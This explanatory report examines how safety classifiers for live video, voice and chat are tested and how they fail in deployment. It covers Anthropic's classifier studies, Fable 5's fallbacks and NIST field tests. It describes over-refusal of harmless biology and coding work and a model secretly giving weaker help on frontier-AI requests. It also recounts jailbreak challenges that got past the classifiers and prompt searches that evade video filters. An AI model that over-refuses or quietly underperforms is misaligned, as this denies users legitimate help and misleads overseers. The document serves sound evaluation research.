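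These longer streams last about 16 seconds, which is short for an interactive session. With the larger budget, the cascade interrupted one of 236 harmless streams. If the risk per second stayed the same and interruptions were independent, about 15% of harmless ten-minute sessions would be cut off. Because this estimate is based on only one interruption, the true figure could be anywhere from about 3% to 60%. A company would need a much larger test to learn whether its users would tolerate such a system.

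On LongLive, a different streaming system, the cascade had an exposure of 2.40 frames without retraining, compared with 50.99 with no defence and 0.60 with the full check. It checked slightly more frames than on the original generator. When the researchers reset the threshold to bring that number back down, exposure rose to 4.23. The ranking of the defences also stayed the same on another version of Self-Forcing. But all these generators derive from the same video model, Wan2.1, so the results give little reason to expect the same probe to work on an unrelated one.

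### How much do the labels matter?

The video model that performs the checks also helps to define what counts as harmful, so the test is biased in its favour. To address this, Cao and colleagues recalculated exposure with other labels. They had SafeWatch, a separate guard model for video, label the same chunks at its own threshold and again at a lower one. They chose the lower threshold so that SafeWatch would flag harmless chunks as often as the original labels did. Fifty people also judged 790 chunks, including every chunk of 70 streams.

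| Source of the labels | No defence | Random checks | Probe and video model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five automatic detectors | 46.25 | 37.20 | 2.35 |
| SafeWatch, own threshold | 28.84 | 21.92 | 0.66 |
| SafeWatch, lower threshold | 61.29 | 52.70 | 9.85 |
| People, 70 streams | 48.6 | 39.1 | 3.1 |

The cascade beat random checks by a wide margin under every set of labels. The size of the remaining risk is much less certain, because the cascade let through between 2% and 16% of the harmful frames, depending on SafeWatch's threshold.

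The human labels support the automatic labels fairly well. If doubtful chunks count as harmful, 96.1% of the chunks the detectors flagged were harmful, and the detectors found 82.8% of all harmful chunks. If doubtful chunks count as safe, the figures are 81.4% and 87.1%. However, the human reviewers saw each chunk as six still frames side by side, so they may have missed harm that is clearer in motion.

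A larger gap is that the detectors, the video model and the human judges all worked on one chunk at a time, each lasting less than a second. If an action is harmful only when several chunks are taken together, both the safety check and the labels could miss it, which would make the exposure figure too low.

### Harm that depends on the order of frames

A clip might show someone climbing over a balcony railing, and the same clip played backwards would show the person climbing back to safety. Both versions contain the same frames, so a check that judges each frame separately can't tell them apart.

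Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *The Temporal Moderation Gap*, set out the argument formally. Suppose a moderator gives each frame $f_t$ a score $s(f_t)$ and blocks the clip if the highest score is above a threshold. For any reordering $\pi$ of the frames:

$$\max_t s(f_{\pi(t)}) = \max_t s(f_t)$$

A moderator that scores each frame separately and uses the highest score ignores the order of the frames. For example, scores of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2 have a maximum of 0.3 in any order. If the same frames are harmless in one order and harmful in another, a moderator that passes the harmless version must also pass the harmful one. A video classifier that averages its frames has the same limitation. Sampling causes a separate problem, because an unsafe frame may fall between the sampled ones. Checking every frame would solve that problem, but these methods would still ignore order.

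To see how often this matters, the researchers generated videos from 123 descriptions in a public safety benchmark and checked eight of each clip's 97 frames. In 52 of the descriptions, the harmful action was made up of innocent-looking steps. For 32.7% of these, at least one of four attempts produced a clip that passed the frame check but that a video language model judged harmful when given the frames in order. Counting each attempt separately, 12.5% produced such a clip. The other descriptions, whose harm depends on the context of a scene, produced none.

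The tests produced 107 clips that passed the check but were harmful when their frames were viewed in order. Checking every frame would have caught 35 of them. The other 72 had no frame above the threshold.

People largely agreed that these clips were harmful. In a study, 110 participants each saw the clips in only one form and rated how harmful they were. A rating above 50 out of 100 counted as a decision to block.

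| What people saw | Harmful clips blocked | Harmless clips blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Video in its original order | 70.6% | 5.0% |
| Eight still frames | 59.8% | 4.6% |
| Video with its frames shuffled | 16.0% | 4.6% |
| Video played backwards | 12.9% | 5.0% |
| One frame | 9.8% | 4.6% |

Shuffling makes a video hard to follow, which could explain part of the drop. But playing it backwards keeps the movement smooth and had an even larger effect, so the order itself matters.

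There is weaker evidence for how common the problem is in real products. No company's live filter was available to test, so the researchers rebuilt one from public tools. They set its threshold using only 30 harmless clips, and a different choice of clips could have moved the 32.7% figure to anywhere between 27% and 62%. An experimental detector that takes order into account distinguished the harmful clips from shuffled copies with an AUC of 0.74. But the researchers had used the same model to decide which clips were harmful, so an independent detector might do worse.

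The study also shows how reusing seeds can inflate the results of any test of generated video. A seed is a random starting number that changes which clip a generator makes from a given prompt. A program that searched for prompts likely to get past the filter appeared to succeed 46.7% of the time when the researchers scored each prompt on the seed used to select it. On new seeds, it succeeded 7.5% of the time, not significantly better than the original descriptions, so much of the apparent success was luck. If one attempt succeeds 7.5% of the time, the probability that at least one of six independent attempts succeeds is $1 - 0.925^6$, or 37%.

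In the live-streaming test, a probe that ignored order did about as well as one that was sensitive to it, probably because each chunk is so short. Order is more useful at the slower stage, where the video model can compare frames. Even there, harmful sequences were the hardest category. Among requests that asked for such a sequence immediately, the cascade let through 3.89 of 15.69 harmful frames, compared with 0.32 of 68.77 for pornography.

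### What has Runway measured?

Runway's new system for live video checks the user's input, then sends frames to a safety classifier while the stream is playing. McDowell reports that a check takes less than half a second on average. In the company's tests, the input check blocked the most problematic material. Borderline requests sometimes got through and produced glimpses of prohibited content, such as nudity, before the stream stopped. After the user has watched the video, but before they can download or share it, a final check covers the whole video, because a frame that looks harmless alone may be harmful in context.

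The company gives no false positive rate or miss rate, and exposure can't be calculated without the miss rate. Suppose a stream runs at 24 frames a second and would show a minute of harmful video if nothing stopped it. A half-second delay lets through 12 frames, while a complete miss lets through 1,440. If the classifier misses 1% of such streams, average exposure is $0.99 \times 12 + 0.01 \times 1{,}440$, or about 26 frames. More than half of that comes from the misses, so eliminating them would reduce exposure more than halving the delay would.

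### Has anyone published similar tests for live voice?

Voice assistants have used streaming checks for longer. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes a classifier that checks whether the model is still speaking in one of its approved voices and can end the conversation if it isn't. The classifier had 100% recall, with precision of 96% in English and 95% in other languages. These figures don't measure how many seconds of the wrong voice a user heard. The card also mentions anecdotal evidence that safety behaviour got worse with background noise, echoes or interruptions while the model was speaking, all of which are common in real calls.

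OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) covers newer models that can listen and speak at the same time. The system checks both the user's and the model's speech during the conversation. It can steer or interrupt an answer, play a safety message or end the call. The published tests measure how often the model's answers were safe, not how well these live checks work. They use difficult requests, some taken from recordings of real users and some synthetic.

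| Share of answers judged safe | Previous model, real audio | GPT-Live-1, real audio | Previous model, synthetic audio | GPT-Live-1, synthetic audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illicit behaviour | 74% | 97% | 63% | 97% |
| Self-harm | 89% | 96% | 72% | 98% |
| Mental health | 90% | 90% | 57% | 84% |
| Emotional reliance | 88% | 82% | 72% | 91% |

On synthetic audio, the new model improved in every category. On real audio, its mental health score stayed the same and its emotional reliance score fell by a statistically insignificant amount. OpenAI says that real conversations tend to be longer and more ambiguous, and that good results on synthetic audio may not carry over to them. It chose the real examples partly because the older models had handled them poorly, which probably makes the new model's improvement look larger than it is.

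OpenAI also hired people to attack the models, but with the system's other safeguards switched off. The card therefore gives no miss rate for the live checks and no measure of how much harmful speech a user hears before the checks act. No other company appears to have published such a measure either.

An exposure test for voice would have to count seconds of speech and couldn't rely on a transcript alone. *AudioGuard* (2026), which presents a safety classifier for audio, points out that a transcript leaves out details such as a child's voice or a harmful sound. The classifier scores the sound and the words separately, then combines the scores. Combining the scores matters for rules such as a ban on false statements in a public figure's voice, which neither the voice nor the words would break alone.

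### Interactive worlds

Interactive world models generate a scene that the user can move through and change. Runway's *Introducing GWM Worlds 2* (2026) describes a system that produces video at 24 frames a second with sound, has no preset session length, and lets users type actions such as a sword slash or a flood. Each action resembles a mid-stream change of request, which Cao and colleagues' probe handled poorly, and a session may contain dozens.

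No public test seems to measure users' exposure to unsafe content when video is generated live. *Project Genie* (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, 2026) announced the first public access to Google's Genie 3 world model, with sessions limited to 60 seconds. Its section on responsible development lists known problems with realism, control and delay, but gives no safety results. In November 2026, *Genie 4 is now available* (Rivas and Kumar, 2026) announced a successor with live audio and editing. Google does not appear to have published safety figures for it.

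Research on interactive video models has concentrated on problems other than safety. The survey *Towards Interactive Video World Modeling* (2026) names user control, long interactions and speed as the three main technical bottlenecks. *Robotic Video World Models* (2026), a survey of video models for robotics, found only a few papers on making video models safer and called for broader safety benchmarks. Existing tests mostly use fixed inputs. *SafeGen-Bench* (2026), for example, tests five models that make a video from an image and a text prompt, along with text and image classifiers meant to block harmful requests. Testing an interactive world model would require a person or program to keep giving it inputs after the first frame appears.

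### Editing images by conversation

Image editors are easier to check than live video, because the product can hold back each finished image until a classifier has examined it. But a user can reach a harmful image through several small edits that each look acceptable. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) warns that someone could perfect a forged document this way, and recommends that security tests cover whole editing sessions instead of single prompts.

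*UniSAFE* (2026) partly addresses this problem by including sessions of four image edits. An AI judge decides whether the result is harmful. It receives all four images but bases its verdict mainly on the last one. A session could therefore pass with a harmful second image and a harmless fourth, even though the user would have seen the second and could have saved it.

Some tests of image quality use longer sessions. *On-Policy Self-Distillation for Multi-Turn Image Editing* (2026) found that earlier editing benchmarks stopped at five edits, and introduced one with 100 sessions of ten edits each. The new benchmark measures the share of sessions in which every edit up to a given point has succeeded. A safety test could use the same design to count the harmful images shown before the system steps in, but no public benchmark appears to do this yet.

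## What have measurements on live traffic found?

Companies have published more figures from live traffic for text chat than for video, though rarely a full set of error rates. Two Anthropic studies give some of the most detailed figures, both for classifiers meant to stop a model from helping with weapons of mass destruction. The first, *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), used a random sample of 5,000 conversations from the Claude.ai chat service. Adding the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, and the amount of computation by 23.7%.

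People seeking a cash reward spent more than 3,000 hours attacking an earlier prototype, and nobody found a single method that worked on all ten test questions. But the prototype also refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, so the attack results alone would have been very misleading about its value. The researchers then described permitted content in more detail, reset the thresholds and varied the training data more. The improved classifiers refused about 1.74% of traffic under rules as broad as the prototype's. The 0.38-point figure comes from a narrower set of rules that covers only chemical weapons.

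Anthropic's summary of the study adds that the 0.38-point increase was not statistically significant. If the model alone refused 1% of conversations, and the two refusal rates came from separate samples of 5,000, the difference between them would have a margin of error of about 0.4 points. Samples of this size can rule out an increase of several points, but they can't distinguish an increase of 0.1 points from one of 0.5.

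### Why does the earlier generation have two refusal rates?

The second study, by Cunningham and colleagues, compares four systems, including Anthropic's later version of the 2025 design. An "exchange classifier" reads a request and its reply together.

| System | Model protected | Threshold setting | Live requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier generation, separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.1% of WildChat refused | 0.073% |
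| Single exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 0.1% of WildChat refused | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | Claude Opus 4 | Second stage alone flags 0.1% of WildChat | 0.036% |
| Cascade with an activation probe | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Not reported | 0.050% |

The last figure comes from the shadow deployment in December 2025. It covers a full month according to the paper's text, but according to a caption, all four rates come from the first week after deployment.

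Cunningham and colleagues cite both the 0.38% from 2025 and their own 0.073% without explaining the difference. The later, stricter limit on refusals is a likely reason. The 2025 thresholds allowed up to 0.5 percentage points of extra refusals on multi-turn WildChat conversations, five times the later limit.

The two studies also counted different things. The 2025 study sampled conversations, while the 2026 study reports a share of requests. If a conversation contains five requests and each has an independent 0.073% chance of refusal, about 0.36% of such conversations will include at least one refusal. The 2025 figure is also the difference between two overall refusal rates that include the model's own refusals, so random variation in the model's behaviour could have affected it.

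The change in rules should have led to more refusals, not fewer, because the later system covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as chemical ones, and broader rules had increased refusals in 2025.

The apparent progress depends heavily on the choice of baseline. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the final system's 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original, but compared with the 0.073% in the table, the drop is 32%. The final system also refused a larger share of requests than the two intermediate ones, although the systems protected different models, whose users may have asked for different things.

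### Did a public chat log predict live refusals?

Anthropic set the thresholds for the first two systems in the table so that each would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public log, or 1,000 items per million. On live traffic, the systems refused about 730 and 380 items per million. The refusal rate on WildChat was therefore 1.4 times the live rate for one system and 2.6 times for the other.

Those are fairly good predictions for an event this rare, and they erred on the side of caution. The detectors that Tehabsim and colleagues tested erred the other way when their thresholds came from curated instructions, flagging more real messages than intended. A log of real conversations is probably a better substitute for live traffic than a curated set of harmless prompts.

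But an operator can't derive a reliable correction factor from two results. The systems differed in design and protected different models, so either the classifiers or the traffic could explain why one prediction was closer. WildChat also contains ChatGPT's replies, not Claude's, which matters for a classifier that reads both sides of an exchange.

The share of requests a classifier blocks also depends on their subject. Requests for help with weapons are rare in most collections of chats, but WildChat contains many requests for explicit stories. A classifier for sexual content might block a large share of the requests in WildChat and almost none of those sent to an office assistant.

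The other systems provide less evidence about WildChat's value. In the third system, Anthropic applied the 0.1% setting only to the second stage, which can refuse a request only if the first stage has flagged it. The whole system should therefore refuse less than 0.1% of WildChat, but Cunningham and colleagues don't report how much less. The 2025 system may have stayed below its 0.5-point limit.

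A developer also needs a large log to set a threshold that only one conversation in a thousand exceeds. With 10,000 conversations, about ten would exceed it, so the true rate could easily be half or twice the target. WildChat has about a million conversations, and using all of them would reduce this error to around 6%.

### What can a shadow deployment show?

A shadow deployment lets a developer measure the flag rate on the product's actual mix of requests without affecting users. For a cascade, it also shows the share of traffic that reaches the second stage, and therefore the running cost. Developers can't reliably get either number from a benchmark.

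The flag rate includes both correct flags and false alarms, so it is not an error rate. Very different classifiers can produce the same rate, and each row of the table is consistent with Anthropic's 0.05%, or 500 flags per million requests.

| Harmful requests per million | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 500 | 0% |
| 100 | 95 | 5 | 405 | 19% |
| 100 | 20 | 80 | 480 | 4% |
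| 1,000 | 450 | 550 | 50 | 90% |

Anthropic's summary describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate "on harmless queries", but the study measured it on all traffic. Treating every flag as a mistake was reasonable for the prototype, because it is implausible that 44% of Claude.ai users were asking about weapons. That assumption is less safe at 0.05%, where genuine attempts to get information about weapons could make up a noticeable share of the flags.

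The flag rate limits how high the false-alarm rate can be. If the system flags 0.05% of all requests, and harmful requests are rare, it can't be wrongly flagging much more than 0.05% of the harmless ones. This is a much tighter limit than a small benchmark can provide. But if one request in 10,000 were harmful, a false-alarm rate of about 0.01% would make half of all flags correct, and the limit is five times that.

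These figures don't include harm that the classifier missed. To count it, someone has to examine traffic that the classifier passed, as researchers did in the Ash audit and in the random sample of Bluesky posts. Otherwise, a classifier that caught nothing and raised few false alarms would look excellent.

Attackers can reveal some of the harmful requests that classifiers miss. In automated tests, the 2025 classifiers had stopped more than 95% of jailbreak attempts. In February 2025, Anthropic put a system of this kind online for a week and invited the public to try to get it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody succeeded in the first five days, but by the end four participants had answers to all eight, and one of them had used a single method for every question. The conditions helped the attackers, because an automatic grader showed them when an answer was good enough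 and Anthropic did not update the classifiers during the week. But a low refusal rate on ordinary traffic would not have revealed this weakness.

A shadow deployment also can't show how users would react to a block, and it can miss faults in the software around the classifier. During the attacks on the 2025 prototype, Sharma and colleagues found that an error in this software let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the output. The classifier's verdicts were right, so a record of them would not have revealed the error.

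### How often did Fable 5's classifiers intervene?

When Claude Fable 5 launched on June 9, 2026, Anthropic used classifiers to detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. The classifiers also looked for attempts at distillation, which means collecting a model's answers to train a competing model. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, could answer a flagged request instead, which Anthropic calls a fallback. The product told the user when this happened.

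The launch figure, fallbacks in fewer than 5% of sessions, is not directly comparable with refusals of 0.05% of requests, because a session can contain many requests and a single flag is enough to count it. The table shows the flag rates per request that would produce a fallback in 5% of sessions if flags were independent.

| Requests per session | Share of requests flagged |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
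| 10 | 0.51% |
| 20 | 0.26% |
| 100 | 0.051% |

If sessions had 100 requests each, which is plausible in agentic coding, the rate per request would be almost the same as in the earlier study. But real flags cluster by topic. If all sessions were equally long, and 5% of them were entirely about biology and triggered a fallback on every request, then 5% of all requests would trigger a fallback. Converting between the rates per session and per request requires data on session lengths and clustering, which Anthropic did not publish with the announcement.

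Even if the figures used the same unit, comparing them would be a poor way to judge accuracy. The earlier classifiers targeted requests for help with a narrow range of weapons, while Fable 5's diverted most questions about biology and chemistry by design. A broader policy leads to more interventions even if the classifier applies it perfectly. The effects of an intervention also differ, because an answer from a slightly weaker model inconveniences the user less than a refusal.

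The average also hid large differences outside biology. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that outside testers' fallback rates varied widely between benchmarks and reached 100% on ProgramBench. A software developer whose work resembled that benchmark could have encountered a fallback in nearly every session, even though the average over all users stayed below 5%.

Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, describes an outcry over the model's system card, which said that the model would identify requests aimed at developing frontier language models and give less effective help without telling the user. Anthropic apologised, said it had "made the wrong tradeoff", and announced that these requests would also visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. The launch figure presumably left out this reduced help because it was not a fallback.

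### What did the later revisions change?

Anthropic has since announced two large reductions, both as percentages. One was the 85% cut in biology-related fallbacks reported in August 2026. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* described the same improvement as 85% fewer flags on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine.

These two statements are equivalent only if nearly all the original fallbacks were harmless elementary questions. Suppose 80 of 100 fallbacks were such questions and the other 20 involved professional research, which the classifier still diverts. Cutting the 80 by 85% leaves 12, so the total falls from 100 to 32, a 68% reduction.

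The cybersecurity figures are similarly ambiguous. Anthropic said that its new safeguards produce 60% fewer false positives and that users of its coding tool Claude Code could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. But part of the reduction comes from a change in policy, because Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for software vulnerabilities and Fable 5 was not. Flagging such a request was correct under the old rules, so allowing it reduces interventions without making the classifier better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

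Percentage reductions also don't show the starting rate. An 85% cut could mean that the fallback rate fell from 4% to 0.6%, or from 0.4% to 0.06%. Anthropic did not publish a miss rate with either announcement. It said it had checked that the new biology classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, which is compatible with some increase in misses.

*Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 falls back on cybersecurity requests less often than Fable 5. Opus 5 is a less capable model with its own safeguards, so its lower rate could reflect looser rules, different users or a better classifier.

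### How much can user complaints show?

Complaints about Fable 5 began almost at once, and The News International covered the problem the day after the launch in *Why Anthropic’s Mythos-class Claude Fable 5 refuses to answer basic biology questions* (2026). *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) describes users whose harmless requests triggered the safeguards, sometimes stopping a session partway through a task. Anthropic had predicted false alarms and later confirmed that they happened.

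The number of complaints is still a poor measure of how common the errors were. Suppose a product handles 10 million harmless requests a day. A classifier with a false positive rate of 0.05% wrongly flags 5,000 of them, and if one affected user in 100 complains in public, there are 50 complaints. A classifier with a rate of 1% wrongly flags 100,000, and if one affected user in 2,000 complains, there are also 50. Someone reading the complaints couldn't tell that the second classifier makes 20 times as many mistakes as the first.

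The share of users who complain can also change quickly. Press coverage leads people to test a filter and post the result, and over-blocking by Fable 5 became a running joke. Constantin quotes an observer who joked after the August revision that the model "still refuses to answer how babies are made". The joke could describe a real refusal, but this is hard to check without the exact prompt and settings.

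Reports about Google's Gemini app in August 2026 are weaker evidence. The AI Downside's *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026), a post on a blog devoted to criticizing AI, says an update tightened the app's safety filters. Users reported that the app then blocked harmless fiction and a question about converting a document to Markdown, a simple text format. However, the release notes mentioned only general improvements from Google's models.

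The blog also cites a fall in the app's Google Play rating, from 4.66 to 3.86 stars in the reviews after the update. Something probably annoyed those reviewers, but the ratings don't show what, and reviewers are not a random sample of users. The blog's other evidence is a test report, posted on August 9, which argued that the filters blocked harmless creative work while letting explicit images through. The update shipped around August 26, so that report can't show what it changed. The posts are a reason to test the filters, but they don't establish that Google tightened them or how often they fail.

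Complaints can also show that false alarms have a commercial cost. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. Perla has an interest in saying this, since a routing company benefits when customers use several models, but his account is consistent with Anthropic's own description of frustrated users.

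The most useful complaints include the exact request, so a developer can rerun it, find which rule caused the flag and look for similar cases. One reproducible example is enough to prove that a kind of error exists, even if a benchmark misses it because it has no such items.

Misses rarely produce complaints from the people involved, because a user who gets dangerous help has a reason to keep quiet. Users who wrongly lose access to a model do have a reason to object, so an operator who adjusts a classifier only in response to complaints will tend to loosen it, even if it already misses too much. Complaints are also an unreliable sign of hidden interventions, because a user who doesn't know that a safeguard has acted may conclude that the model is bad at the task.

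Stored traffic gives an operator better evidence than complaints do, since reviewers can also examine flagged requests that nobody complained about. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it required 30-day retention of all traffic on the model, partly to find and reduce false positives. Business customers objected to the loss of privacy. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic let eligible customers use the model with no data retained and announced a system that keeps the data in the customer's own cloud storage. Under that system, customers do any human review by default, so Anthropic may have to rely on them to learn how often the classifiers are wrong.

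## How can tests be made to resemble real use, before and after release?

Before release, a developer can get closest to real use by testing on conversations from its own product, though what the results mean depends on how it selects those conversations. OpenAI reports results on such conversations in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. It introduced these "production benchmarks" with ChatGPT agent in 2025, when its older test set had become too easy. According to OpenAI, the agent's answers on the older set were safe at least 98.8% of the time in all eight categories, and 100% of the time in six. OpenAI describes the newer set as multilingual, with long exchanges instead of single messages.

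These conversations come from real traffic but are not a random sample of it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that the company built the set around cases its existing models handled poorly, and that the error rates don't represent average traffic. OpenAI also runs these tests without its other safeguards, so the tests don't measure how well its classifiers work.

Hard cases are useful for finding weaknesses, but they can make a replacement classifier look better than it is. Suppose two classifiers each miss 10% of harmful requests, independently of each other. On 100 harmful requests that the old one missed, the old one scores 0% and the new one about 90%, although they are equally good. A developer needs a random sample of requests to compare them fairly or to learn how often users will encounter an error.

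### Replaying stored conversations

Old logs contain only the old model's replies, but a classifier that checks output will have to judge the new model's. In June 2026, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, described how OpenAI generates the new replies in advance:

1. Take a random sample of user messages from recent conversations, each with everything that came before it.
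2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Have another model label each reply for 20 kinds of failure, such as sexual content or deceiving the user about tool use. The share of replies with each failure is the forecast.
4. After release, label live replies in the same way and compare.

The study forecasts the model's behaviour, not a classifier's errors. But a developer could run its classifier on the same replies to estimate the flag rate before release.

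The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. In the 13 cases where a failure's live rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays correctly predicted the direction of change 12 times and the production benchmarks 7 times. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the live rate. For GPT-5.4, however, the replays were no more accurate overall than assuming no change, because many rates had barely moved.

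The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 failures per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, 21 times as high. The largest errors came mainly from differences between the test software and the live product, not from changes in what users asked. Developers should therefore replay conversations through software that is as close to the live system as possible.

Tools make this harder, because a file or website may have changed since the original conversation. Williams and colleagues had a language model imitate the tools in coding sessions, then showed another model a real session and a simulated one and asked which was real. It chose the simulated session 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to guessing, when the simulator also had the original session, the matching code, past tool results and read-only access to network services.

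### Privacy and unrepresentative volunteers

Testing on private conversations raises a privacy objection. OpenAI therefore used only conversations from people who allow it to use their data to improve its models, removed identifying information automatically and published only overall rates. It also left out temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files. These exclusions limit what the test covers. For example, someone planning misuse might well prefer a temporary chat, which the forecasts would not include.

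Outside researchers rarely have access to private logs. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested whether WildChat could replace these logs. WildChat users volunteered their conversations in 2023 and 2024, and about two thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages.

Volunteers' conversations from WildChat were a better substitute for recent private conversations than one might expect. Across three OpenAI models, Williams and colleagues found that forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private conversations. Individual forecasts could be much further off, with 95% of those in Sheahan and Carroll's analysis falling within a factor of 11. Errors were about 37 times larger for six kinds of failure linked to tool use than for the rest. WildChat is therefore a reasonable source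 for testing an ordinary chatbot but a poor one for testing an agent.

### What can simulated users add?

A replay ends after one new reply, so it can't show how a user would react to a block. Williams and colleagues tried simulating further messages in early experiments and found no meaningful improvement in their forecasts. But they were forecasting overall failure rates, so simulated users may still help test what happens after a block.

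OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra include simulated attackers that change their approach after each answer. The model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of an attacker's $n$ attempts. Some of the attackers were not used in the model's training, so the test also measures resistance to unfamiliar methods.

Imitating ordinary users is harder. In the Oxford study of medical advice, simulated conversations failed to predict the problems that real people had. A simple check, modeled on OpenAI's test of simulated tools, is whether a judge can tell simulated messages from real ones. But a simulator can pass that check and still misrepresent how often users do things. For example, every message might look natural even if simulated users repeated refused requests twice as often as real users do.

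Simulated users are therefore better for finding faults than for estimating how often they occur. Direct comparisons of how simulated and real users behave after a safety block would help, but they appear scarce.

### Field tests with recruited people

The US standards institute NIST combines fixed prompts with tests by real people in its ARIA programme (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI). NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) describes three levels:

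- **Model testing** checks an application's claimed abilities, using a fixed list of prompts.
- **Red teaming** asks people to make the application break its rules.
- **Field testing** examines how people use the application for ordinary purposes.

In *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, Amironesei, Godil and colleagues report on a pilot in which five organisations submitted seven applications. The tasks were harmless substitutes for dangerous ones. In one, an application had to discuss a television series without giving away the plot, much as a chatbot must withhold dangerous information. An application broke the rules if it released forbidden information or withheld permitted information, so the test covered both misses and false refusals.

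The pilot's full report (NIST, 2025) gives detailed scores for three of the applications. The table shows average scores across the five questions that reviewers answered at all three levels. Scores run from 0 to 10, and higher scores mean more risk.

| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.7 | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| Television guide | 2.3 | 3.7 | 2.9 |
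| Meal planner | 6.3 | 3.4 | 2.8 |

NIST warns against comparing the applications with each other, because they did different tasks. But for each application, the fixed prompts gave different results from the tests with people, making the travel planner look safer and the meal planner look riskier. The choice of prompts probably explains part of the difference. The meal planner had only eight fixed prompts, including one asking for a recipe for someone with coeliac disease and another asking for burgers "the more raw, the better".

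In 111 of 741 judgments (15%), human reviewers could not decide whether an application had broken its rules.

The main objection to field tests is cost. NIST expected that the tests might need several thousand participants, while the pilot's reviewers labelled 508 conversations. Even thousands of people would be too few to measure rare harm. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, 508 conversations would contain 0.05 harmful ones on average. Recruited people also follow instructions and don't usually arrive in a crisis or with a real plan to cause harm.

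However, field tests can measure false refusals and people's reactions to them at a reasonable cost. If a classifier interrupts 25 of 500 harmless sessions, the false refusal rate is 5%, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. A developer can also recruit people whose work is likely to trigger the classifier, such as biologists or nurses. Even a small test with them would show a serious problem if there were one. In September 2026, NIST published a manual for planning such tests.

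### What can a staged release show?

In a staged release, a developer gives a new system to a few users before everyone else. The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra went first to a limited set of organisations, and that ChatGPT's paying customers were due to get it within days. OpenAI had at first restricted its own employees' use of the model and monitored it with a system that alerts people who can stop a task.

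Unlike a shadow deployment, a staged release exposes some users to the new classifier's decisions, so the operator can count how many retry, explain themselves or leave. If the release starts with selected organisations, they may behave very differently from the public. Choosing users at random and keeping a similar group on the old classifier allows a fair comparison of the two classifiers.

Each group still has to be large. Suppose the old classifier flags 0.05% of requests and the new one flags 0.1%. With 100,000 requests per group, the operator would see about 50 and 100 flags, a difference too large to attribute to chance. With 10,000 per group, it would see about 5 and 10, which could easily be chance. Flags cluster among certain users, so the real test would need more requests.

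A short testing stage can miss attacks that take time to develop. In Anthropic's public challenge, for example, the first success came only after five days.

### How can an operator monitor a classifier without labels?

After release, an operator knows what its classifier decided, but usually not whether the decision was right. It can still check whether the classifier's scores have changed. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested this in June 2026, mainly with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic. This compares the most recent scores with a stored set from normal traffic:

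$$D = \max_x \left|F_{\text{recent}}(x) - F_{\text{normal}}(x)\right|$$

Here $F(x)$ is the share of scores at or below $x$. If 2% of normal scores and 32% of recent scores are above 0.5, then $D$ is at least 0.30.

Leong fed four classifiers 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 of a different kind, most of them harmful. The KS test covered the latest 100 or 200 scores. To limit false alarms, Leong ran the test on 50 harmless streams, recorded the highest $D$ in each, and set the threshold at the 97th percentile of these values.

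| Classifier | False alarms per harmless stream | Delay, reworded harmful requests | Delay, requests in Singlish | Delay, known jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 9.5% | 28 prompts | 32 | 24 |
| Text-Moderation | 2.0% | 35 | 33 | 25 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3.0% | 70 | 94 | 42 |
| ShieldGemma | 8.0% | 86 | 83 | 28 |

All 800 test streams eventually triggered an alarm, and Leong counted 694 (86.8%) as valid detections. In the others, the alarm came before the change, or a matching harmless stream also triggered one. With the 100-score window, valid detections took about 40 prompts on average.

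These results are much better than an operator should expect. The traffic switched from entirely harmless to mostly harmful all at once, and the test measured a change in scores, not a loss of accuracy. When Leong mixed the new material into normal traffic in a simulation, it had to make up about 20% of the stream before the KS test detected the change 80% of the time. CUSUM and EWMA, two methods that add up small deviations over time, could detect a 4% share but took more than 900 prompts.

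The false-alarm rates are also too high for a large product. Each harmless stream had 500 prompts, so a product with a million messages a day handles the equivalent of 2,000 streams. Even a 2% rate would produce about 40 false alarms a day. When Leong set DeBERTa's threshold on one kind of harmless prompt and then tested it on a mixture that included code and creative writing, false alarms rose from 4.3% to 23.4% of streams. Resetting the threshold on the mixture reduced the rate to 2.6%.

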